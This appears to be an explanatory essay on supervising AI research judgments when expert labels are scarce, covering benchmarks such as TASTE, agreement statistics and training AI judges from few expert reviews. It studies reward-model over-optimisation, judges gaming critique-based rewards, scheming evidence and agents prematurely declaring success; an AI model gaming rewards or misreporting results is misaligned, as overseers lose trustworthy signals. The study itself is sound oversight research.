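# Supervising AI research judgments when expert labels are scarce

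## What a research judgment is and why labels are scarce

A research judgment is an assessment that a person or an AI system makes during research, such as which proposal to pursue, which method will work, or what a result shows. AI systems now write proposals, rank them and interpret experiments faster than experts can check the work. Developers need examples of good judgment to train a system to judge well or to test whether it does. These examples are usually expert labels, which are scores or preferences from qualified people. Such labels are scarce, and on some questions even qualified people give wrong ones.

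Suppose a laboratory has a thousand AI-written proposals and can run fifty. *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety proposals (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), started from human-written proposals that each assume about four months of work by one or two researchers and a computing budget of $15,000 a month. At that rate, fifty projects cost up to $3 million in computing and the full thousand up to $60 million, so the laboratory has to choose before it knows how any of them turns out. Writing the proposals is much easier than running them. Baig and colleagues had a model draft 80 for each research question. An AI grader cut the 80 to 20, an AI agent picked 3 of those with some human feedback on diversity, and experts scored only those 3. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks take far longer to verify than to propose a solution for, and research proposals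 are a clear example.

### The judgments at stake

Someone has to choose a problem before there are proposals to compare. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, count this choice as part of research taste, along with designing experiments and interpreting their results. Their benchmark leaves out this choice and gives every AI system a fixed problem.

Picking fifty proposals from a thousand requires comparing them, and studies use different standards of comparison. Baig and colleagues test whether a model prefers the proposals that experienced safety researchers prefer. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, test whether a model can tell which of two papers has more citations. Both teams call the skill taste, which generally means skill at research judgment, but they measure different versions of it. A model could be good at identifying the more cited paper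 and bad at matching safety researchers' preferences.

Predicting a result is a narrower task with a definite answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) give a judge descriptions of two ideas, such as two methods of getting a chatbot past its safety training, and ask which one performs better on a set of benchmarks. The right answer is the idea that wins on more benchmarks. Without a prediction, someone has to build and test both ideas to find out which one that is.

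After an experiment has run, someone must interpret the results. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 decisions from 26 projects in which AI agents did the research and senior researchers corrected them. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems. The agent planned to retest with a larger model, relying on a project note that earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the evaluation. The senior researcher kept the small model, and a later audit found that the scoring program had skipped extracting answers from the generated text. A larger model would have run into the same fault. In another project, an agent fitting a cloth simulation had held four of six parameters at zero in every run, and it proposed searching the other two more finely. The agent itself had chosen the zeros earlier, and nobody had ever measured those four parameters.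 In 88 of the 248 cases the agent overlooked a suspicious result, and in 47 it declared success or failure before the experiments justified it.

The last kind of judgment is weighing a whole body of evidence. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose each paper has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how AI agents behave, and that assumption has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is one in five. A reader who treats the papers as independent can therefore be badly overconfident, even if each paper is sound on its own terms.

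### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write down the rule they use. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment on it is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining a hundred papers into one estimate of risk is such a task.

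AI judgment already looks strong on tasks with a built-in score. Jaffe and Sherburn had models direct experiments on eight machine-learning tasks, with a separate fixed model writing all the code. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach comparable scores. The designers chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they note that this may overstate progress on research taste more broadly. Sun and colleagues collected decisions in which a model has to choose between an agent's plan and the researcher's correction. The best model accuracy with access to the project record was 63.5%, while researchers new to the projects reached 73.4%. Sun and colleagues kept cases on which models' answers varied, so these figures describe contested decisions and are weak evidence about research decisions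 in general. Still, the contrast is reason enough not to assume that models that score well on easily scored tasks also have good judgment on tasks without a clear score.

### Too little time, or the wrong answer

Labels run short for two different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched.

Sometimes experts could judge well but lack the time. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too difficult or too voluminous for people to check fully unaided. In *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that discussions of scalable oversight focus on difficulty and neglect volume. Shlegeris considers the more central case to be one in which a person could eventually understand any single action of an AI system, but the system takes far too many actions for a person to study each one long enough. The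 overseer then has to limit the human time spent on each action, and misses any problem too subtle to notice within that limit. Labels can also arrive too late to be useful, even when there are enough of them. In the projects of Sun and colleagues, senior researchers checked the work several times a day, and each intervention took attention that could have gone to another project.

In other cases, experts have the time and still get the answer wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. In a smaller, more recent example, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and found that mathematical complexity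 often misled them on pairs of ideas in which the more complex one performed worse. Asking more people does not correct this kind of error, because a vote tends to cancel out random slips, such as misreading a proposal, but not a bias that the voters share. On 45 difficult pairs, the majority verdict of five experts was right 48.9% of the time.

The boundary between the two shortages is blurry. Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the budget of an entire AI project, and then it hardly matters whether an expert could check it in principle. But the distinction matters a good deal when choosing a method.

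Three remedies mainly save expert time. Careful elicitation gets more reliable labels from each hour of it, an AI judge (a model that scores or compares pieces of research) can use a small number of expert reviews to assess many more items, and a selection rule sends experts the items where their review is most useful. But a judge trained on flawed labels learns to reproduce their flaws. Bowkis and colleagues add that training for human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

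Developers can counter shared error with outcome labels, which they compute from a delayed outcome such as an experimental result or a citation count. These labels don't depend on expert opinion, but developers have to wait for them. Breaking a judgment into smaller parts, or having two AI systems debate it in front of a judge, could help with both shortages. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the parts will still call for judgment and existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated. They also name the option of training AI systems on judgments that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to judgments that people can't. Nobody can measure that carry-over directly without some way to grade the uncheckable judgments.

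### How a label changes a model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on more examples, each consisting of an input and the answer the model should give. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, with the winning idea in each pair as the answer.

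Reinforcement learning does not need a model answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Tong and colleagues use a variant called group relative policy optimisation, in which an attempt counts as good or bad only relative to the others in its group. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the failures get −1.

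A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a mathematics problem, and takes very little effort to produce. No such check exists for a research proposal, so an AI judge has to supply the reward. A judge used this way is called a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to grade the training attempts, which far outnumber the collected preferences. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, because the model being trained has learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

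Tong and colleagues combined both sources of reward. They trained a judge with a verifiable reward, which was 1 if the judge named the more cited of two published papers and 0 otherwise. They then used the judge as the reward model for another model that proposes new ideas, which have no citation counts to check against.

### Comparing two items, in both orders

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and says which is better. Tong and colleagues prefer this to scoring ideas singly because ideas have no objective, universal scale and are easier to tell apart side by side. But comparing every pair of the laboratory's thousand proposals would take 499,500 comparisons, so Tong and colleagues hold tournaments only within small groups of attempts and use each idea's share of wins as its reward.

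Language models also tend to favour an item because of its position. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. To account for this, Wen and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and count the answer as correct only if the judge picks the better item both times. Tong and colleagues do the same.

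Under this rule, a judge that guesses independently each time scores about 25%, because it has a ½ × ½ chance of being right in both orders. A judge that always picks the item shown first scores 0%, because its choice changes whenever the order is swapped. A judge with a steady but irrelevant preference, such as for the title that comes first in the alphabet, scores about 50%. Before training, the smallest model that Tong and colleagues tested scored 5.3%, which is too low to be explained by independent guessing but could be explained by a strong habit of choosing by position.

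The rule also makes it harder to interpret GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% before fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues describe as close to chance. That description fits a judge whose preferences are arbitrary but stay the same in both orders. But a judge that is right 72% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would also score about 52%, since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52. The score alone doesn't show whether the model was ignorant or inconsistent. Baig and colleagues instead average the model's predictions over the two orders, which keeps the chance level at 50%. Chance is also 50% for the human experts of Wen and colleagues, who gave one answer per pair.

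### What expert labels cost

We can calculate the expert time behind each label from figures published by Baig and colleagues. Their researchers assessed 45 research questions, with three proposals each, in nine groups of five questions. Four researchers read each group, each spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion with a partner, for a total of 90 expert-hours. Each researcher therefore covered 15 proposals in 150 minutes, or one every 10 minutes. That pace seems ordinary, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study averaged 9.1 minutes per pair of ideas. After the team kept only confident and clear preferences, 92 usable pairs remained, about one per expert-hour. Even that figure overstates the yield, because the pairs draw on just 50 proposals and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

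At 10 minutes per proposal, one person would need about 167 hours to read the laboratory's thousand proposals. Having four people read each proposal would take about 667 hours of reading in total. A well-funded laboratory could pay for that once.

Training takes far more labels. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much a model improves when an expert grades every attempt directly, with a stronger AI model acting as the expert. This took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At 10 minutes each, a human expert would need about 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work, to train one model on one task. This estimate could be too high or too low. Skipping the discussions would reduce the time to 6 minutes per sample and the total to 10,000 hours, but the grades would be somewhat less reliable. On the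 other hand, the experiment plans in Ye and Benton's alignment research task run to about 1,000 words, compared with 200 to 250 for the proposals in TASTE, so a careful reader would need longer for each.

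## How reliable expert judgments of research are

Nobody has run the proposals in TASTE, so the experts' preferences can't be checked against results. Baig and colleagues instead measured, at each stage of building the benchmark, how often a second qualified person, working separately, preferred the same proposal. On first reading, their researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

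### How TASTE collected its labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have prompted it. One question was what research would help when a benchmark shows strong defences against malicious instructions but new attacks keep getting through in deployment. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, including some they wrote themselves, and three new AI-written proposals for each, for a total of 135 proposals.

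Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored each proposal from 1 to 5. A 1 is a typical idea from a language model, a 3 is what a junior research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 is the work of an experienced full-time researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each set of three. The instructions allowed ties and asked for a few well-founded preferences rather than forced choices. Nearly three-quarters of the scores were 2s or 3s, so most of the proposals seemed fairly close in quality.

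Four researchers scored each set alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their own scores. This follows a tradition called structured expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question, receive feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. The IDEA protocol, which Baig and colleagues say their procedure resembles, puts a discussion between the two rounds. The aim is to catch slips, such as a misread paragraph, before anyone treats the score as final. Neither pair hears the other's discussion, so agreement between the pairs can't come from one researcher persuading another.

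The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, for proposals answering the same question.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only for strong-confidence preferences, and overall agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 53% to 68%, but six points of that come from restricting the data to strong-confidence preferences and the other nine from discussion. To check whether discussion merely averages two opinions, they averaged the partners' original scores instead. Agreement was then 57%, no better than without averaging.

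However, the 59% comes from only 70 comparisons and the 68% from only 58. Even if we treat the comparisons as independent, the nine-point gain has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement was only about two points higher than on first reading. Discussion probably helps, but TASTE is weak evidence for how much.

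### From all preferences to 92 clear ones

Three filters produce the final benchmark. The first keeps a pair of proposals only if some researcher, whom Baig and colleagues call the anchor, had strong confidence in their own ratings of both after discussion. The second requires the anchor's two scores to differ by at least two points, and the anchor's preference becomes the label. Pairs can combine proposals from different questions, which gives many more pairs. For these pairs, requiring the score gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. The first two filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the third filter caps each proposal at ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs.

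For many of these pairs, nobody outside the anchor's discussions had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the two outside researchers who had rated it, and checked whether the anchor's choice had the higher score. Excluding ties, it did in 77% of cases, over 85 pairs. They think this slightly understates agreement, because one researcher may mark more harshly than another, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

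The 77% agreement also depends on which pairs the cap removes. When the team chose which pairs to remove at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Dropping every pair that contained one of the four most common proposals left 52 pairs, with about 70% agreement.

Another limitation is that three researchers provided 79 of the 92 labels, and four of the ten provided none. A model that does well on TASTE has therefore mostly matched the judgments of three people, on cases where they felt sure and saw a wide gap. A laboratory choosing among a thousand proposals would face many closer calls, and TASTE provides little evidence on whether experts can make those reliably.

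Two side collections give some idea of how reliable expert judgments are under less favourable conditions. Agreement was much lower on 24 additional questions that started from existing papers and had only four of the researchers as raters, and Baig and colleagues kept that data out of the benchmark. In the other collection, researchers compared AI-written proposals with human-written ones, without confidence ratings or discussion. Each side won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. Labels that noisy would produce a result close to a tie even if one side's proposals were clearly better, so the result is weak evidence that the AI proposals were as good as the human ones.

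### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, they differed on how fully a proposal had to answer the question. Ten minutes of conversation or a clearer text could plausibly remove most of these disagreements, which make up 37% of the total.

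The two largest causes were more fundamental. Researchers had different empirical expectations in 23% of the disagreements, for instance about whether a technique would generalise, and they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently in 21%. The remaining 19% fell into no clear group. One pair argued over a proposal to check whether methods for getting past a model's safety training leave detectable side effects. One researcher ranked it first as a simple, foundational step, while the other found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. By the end they fully understood each other, but both kept their rankings.

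An experiment could eventually show which of two researchers' empirical expectations was right. It's much less clear that anything could settle a disagreement about how to weigh novelty against tractability, since the researchers may simply want different things from a project. Any measure of accuracy based on agreement has to treat every disagreement as somebody's mistake, including disagreements of this kind.

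### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the other. Two researchers agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2A − 1)).

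Agreement of 53% then corresponds to researchers who are right about 62% of the time. At 68% agreement they would be right 80% of the time, and at 77%, about 87%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because either of the two researchers can err. Even a perfect judge of proposals would match the TASTE labels only about 87% of the time, because about 13% of the labels would be wrong. A very good judge should still be able to beat 77%, which is an estimate of how often another researcher would match the labels.

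When agreement is near 50%, a small change in it greatly changes the formula's estimate of p. The 53% figure comes from 370 comparisons, so sampling error would allow a range of about 48% to 58%, and p could be between 50% and 70%. No value of p gives agreement below 50%, so the 49% after discussion must be due to noise or a failure of the assumptions.

Some of the assumptions do look doubtful. The formula gives both researchers the same accuracy, but the anchors in TASTE are confident and the outside researchers may not be. If the two accuracies are a and b, the relation becomes

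2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If outside researchers are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement implies that the labels are right 95% of the time. Unequal difficulty, by contrast, makes the formula overestimate accuracy. If half the pairs were obvious to everyone and half were pure guesswork, agreement would be 75% and the formula would put accuracy at 85%, but true accuracy would be 75%. As long as errors are independent and nobody does worse than guessing, 77% agreement still means that at least 77% of the labels are right.

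The most doubtful assumption is that the researchers' errors are independent. All ten came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, and they may well share blind spots, which would raise their agreement but not their accuracy. If they share a bias, like the one that misled the experts predicting experimental results, even the 77% lower bound no longer holds.

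### How models compare

Baig and colleagues tested how well 19 models could predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher after discussion. Each model saw both proposals and the researchers' scoring instructions. Fable 5 did best, predicting correctly 60% of the time, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59%. The lowest score was 41%. The figure for human researchers, given above, is 77%.

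With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about five percentage points. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's overall score of 60% isn't good evidence of any skill on its own. Two other results make some skill more likely. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs that combine different questions, and its overall score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) went from low to maximum. It improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved with effort in both settings.

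Errors in the labels explain only part of the gap to human researchers. Under the equal-accuracy assumption, a model that matches 60% of the labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 also scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside comparisons supported the label. The labels on those pairs should be more trustworthy.

The comparison with people is still not entirely fair, because researchers had a partner to correct their misreadings before they settled on a score, while each model worked alone.

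Giving models the scoring instructions helped most of them and raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of researchers' past ratings had mixed effects. With both instructions and examples, Kimi K3 rose to 66% while Claude Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' written justifications suggest why examples can backfire. One model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marks down work built on synthetic data and saves high scores for concrete security measurements, then chose accordingly. Such a profile of a researcher's habits might not help much with an unfamiliar kind of proposal.

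Models had two more specific problems, the first of which was inconsistency. Even when predictions were averaged over both orders, models whose answers shifted more when the order changed tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.46). Some of that shift was unrelated to order. Qwen3.7-Max, which had the 25-point shift mentioned earlier, still shifted by 16 points on average when it answered the same prompt again. Fable 5 shifted by about 4 points both when the order changed and when the prompt was repeated.

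The second problem is that models give too much weight to the question that prompted the proposals. Researchers and models had the same instructions to judge the ideas themselves and disregard how closely they answered the question. Yet on pairs answering the same question, 42% of the models' justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% on other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs. There are only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the justifications also suggest that the models gave the question too much weight.

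Baig and colleagues also had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely matched their judgments of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' labels. Their judgments of novelty matched the labels considerably better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with their overall preferences. The models could apparently detect something that researchers cared about, but made little use of it when choosing between proposals overall. If this holds up on more data, part of the gap between models and researchers comes from how the models weight these criteria, which may be easier to correct through training than missing knowledge.

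Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the benchmark in November and found two newer models near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, below it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that the same model leads TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of how efficiently a model chooses experiments, but cautions that leakage may have inflated the score. These results make it risky to infer skill at judging proposals from skill at choosing experiments, though one model on two imperfect benchmarks doesn't prove that the skills are separate.

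### Asking for a narrower judgment

TASTE gets reliable labels by discarding most of the judgments it collects. Another approach is to ask experts something easier to agree on. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which arguments can still make progress. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Experts read a short text that defends a position on such a question, followed by a critique of it, and rate the critique rather than answer the question themselves.

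The reasoning is that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about an argument, particularly when they see exactly what it responds to. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is serious for some versions of the theory but nearly irrelevant to a text that explicitly considers only finite cases.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique is that the premise that all her beliefs are true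 contains a hidden moral claim, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Cooper and colleagues chose this example for display, so it isn't evidence of how often raters agree in general, but it shows that they can agree closely on a topic that philosophers have never settled.

Raters also score each critique on separate qualities, including centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the position), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness and clarity. These scores vary more between raters than the overall score does. For a critique of approval voting, in which voters may back several candidates, four raters gave strength scores between 0.55 and 0.94, but their overall scores were between 0.27 and 0.35. One rater gave 0.94 for strength and 0.34 for centrality, a product of 0.32, while another gave 0.55 and 0.50, a product of 0.28. These two raters seem to have had much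 the same view but divided it differently between the two scales, so Cooper and colleagues advise using only the product.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets out how the dataset scores a model against the human rater. For a critique that the human found reasonably clear, the loss is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

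where Δ is the difference between the two ratings, dead weight is the share of the critique that does no critical work, and single issue is the extent to which it sticks to one point. If the human gave clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight, because ratings of a text the rater couldn't follow mean little. Claude Opus 4 fell for the first Aunt Dahlia critique, with 1.0 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The main human rater gave 1.0, 0 and 0. Strength and correctness alone therefore add 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28 to the model's loss on that item.

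The dataset is larger than TASTE, with 951 rated critiques, but it depends even more on one rater. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and the next most active rater 211. When ratings differed widely, the raters discussed them, and anyone who had overlooked something could add a revised rating. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. This takes little effort and can catch slips, but it misses any mistake that she and the models share. A model could also score well by recognising style, because the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the team's long critiques are almost always strong.

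Models' scores rose roughly in line with their general capability on these ratings, but not on TASTE. This is perhaps partly because the flaw in a bad argument is usually visible in the text, while the value of a proposal depends on experiments nobody has run and on what the field already knows. The style shortcut may also contribute. Extra reasoning typically didn't help, and Cooper and colleagues describe a common failure in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without much reasoning.

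### Agreement in peer review

Conferences already collect thousands of expert judgments of research, which could serve as labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. This gives about twelve times as many items as TASTE has pairs, without recruiting any new raters. However, the reviewers scored complete papers rather than proposals, so a low score may reflect flaws in how an experiment was run that nobody could have foreseen from the plan.

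The labels also can't be more consistent than the reviewing. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its reviewing again.

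The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers. This matches the figure for TASTE but is less impressive, because chance agreement is higher at NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would both reject 56% of papers and both accept 6%, agreeing on 62%. Chance agreement on a TASTE pair is 50%. The committees' agreement was therefore about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect, and the TASTE researchers' was a little over halfway.

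TASTE keeps only pairs that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart, while a conference has to decide on every submission, including the many near the borderline. The comparison therefore doesn't show that judgments made in ten minutes from a short proposal are more reliable than a full committee review. Before the score-gap filter, strong-confidence agreement between TASTE researchers was 68%, and across all their preferences it was close to chance. Anyone who uses review scores as training labels could likewise keep only papers with clearly high or clearly low scores. The labels would be more reliable, but the model would not be trained on borderline cases.

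## Training an AI judge from a small number of expert reviews

Grading every training attempt would take an expert about 17,000 hours per task, so Ye and Benton give nearly all the grading to an AI judge and have the expert correct the judge as training goes on.

### The training loop

In the research task, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads a proposal for an alignment project and writes a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. The experiment should take one person about a week, and the plan has to explain why it should come first. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two research fellowships.

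A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stands in for the human expert. It writes a report on a plan's strengths and weaknesses and then gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the work of a median alignment researcher. The AI judge is another copy of Haiku 4.5, so it starts out about as capable as the model it grades. Training then runs in a loop:

1. Haiku writes plans, and reinforcement learning trains it on the judge's scores.
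2. Every 50 steps, the expert scores about 100 fresh plans. (A step is one update of the model's weights, based on 128 plans.)
3. If the expert's average score has clearly fallen, training stops, because the model has begun to over-optimise against the judge.
4. The expert writes reviews of some current plans, Ye and Benton use them to update the judge, and training resumes.

The checks are frequent because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse once it had happened.

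Ye and Benton tried two main ways of updating the judge. The one that uses fewer resources changes only the judge's prompt. A strong model reads ten plans with the expert's and the judge's reviews, then writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. Ye and Benton generate ten rubrics this way, test them on 960 plans that the expert has also scored, and combine the three that agree best with the expert.

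The more demanding method is fine-tuning, which trains the judge to reproduce the expert's full written reviews, including the final scores. Fine-tuned judges are harder to exploit, so this version skips the regular checks and updates the judge at fixed intervals. In its lighter form, the expert reviews 3,000 plans at the start and another 1,500 after every 250 steps. The judge grades 32,000 plans in each 250-step interval, or about 21 for each new expert review.

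### How much of the improvement each judge recovers

To compare judges, Ye and Benton use the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

All three quantities are average scores from the expert. The baseline is the model before training, and the maximum is the same model after training directly on the expert's scores. For the experiment plans, direct training raised the score by 18 points, so a method that raised it by 9 would recover 50% of the gap. The maximum depends partly on judgment, since Ye and Benton stopped direct training manually when the model's outputs began to lose variety.

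They ran the same comparison on a second task, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acts as the expert. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert reviews it needed than direct training, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews.

| Judge | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
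| Untrained | 39% | 8% |
| Rubric in the prompt | about 35%, 30 times fewer | up to 35%, 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written reviews | 100%, 10 times fewer | about 80%, 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer |

For the experiment plans, using rubrics worked no better than using the untrained judge, which needed the expert only to decide when to stop. With one or two runs per method, 35% and 39% are best treated as a tie. Showing the judge examples of the expert's grading didn't help much either. On the stories, where the untrained judge was much weaker, rubrics helped, but almost all the gain came in the first round. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable judges may gain less from explicit guidance.

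The rubric version used most of its expert reviews to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Ten reviews are enough to write a rubric, but reliably measuring how well its scores agree with the expert's takes about a thousand. On the stories, fine-tuning the judge on a small number of reviews made it agree with the expert less than before, and agreement improved only with more reviews and repeated passes over them. A laboratory therefore can't start fine-tuning with fifty reviews and expect each one to make the judge a little better.

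### Written reviews and bare scores

In the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict only the expert's number, without the written review. It received 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more in each round, as much data as their most heavily trained judge. The model over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but that agreement quickly collapsed again. The judge trained on the same amount of data with full reviews held up for 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gap.

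A judge trained on the expert's comments without the scores recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge trained on an equal number of full reviews. It saw the comments while grading a story, then learned to produce the same assessment without them. Human experts could perhaps write only comments and skip the numerical score, which they often find hard to use consistently.

One plausible reason is that a score of 40 alone doesn't show whether a plan lacked a control group or was just badly explained. A judge given only the number can associate it with anything low-scoring plans share, such as length or tone, which the model writing the plans can easily change. A written review narrows down the possible reasons for a low score.

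A judge trained on written feedback can still game its reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges trained by reinforcement learning to match human critiques. When the reward was the share of the human's points that the judge also made, the judge learned to produce far too many critiques, and its benchmark performance fell. A reward that also penalised surplus points worked for longer, but eventually the judge began repeating the same critique. Ye and Benton avoid this problem because their judge imitates reviews directly and earns no reward for resembling them.

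They also tested whether some reviews are more useful than others. They picked outputs from a pool of about 100, choosing either those on which the judge's repeated scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better judge than picking at random. The difference between two rubrics written from the same reviews was larger than the difference between the selection methods' averages.

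That result probably doesn't extend to training with thousands of labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the results of conventional training on 200,000. Their judge estimates its own uncertainty, which helps determine what to have labeled next, and they update it continuously as labels arrive. But they credit the gain to several features together, so it doesn't measure the contribution of selection alone.

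### Why a correlated judge helps at first

An AI judge can improve a model even if it is wrong about many individual plans. Suppose one small training step raises or lowers the probability of each plan in proportion to the judge's relative score, meaning how far the plan's score is above or below the average for its proposal. Ye and Benton show that the expert's average score then changes by approximately

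change in expert score ≈ η × average of (judge's relative score × expert's relative score)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The average is positive whenever the two sets of relative scores are positively correlated.

For example, suppose the expert scores four equally likely plans 60, 50, 45 and 45. The average is 50, so the expert's relative scores are +10, 0, −5 and −5. If the judge's relative scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, it has overrated the second plan, but the average product is still (10 + 0 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 5. If η is 0.1, the first two plans become 10% more likely and the other two 10% less likely, and the average expert score rises from 50 to 50.5.

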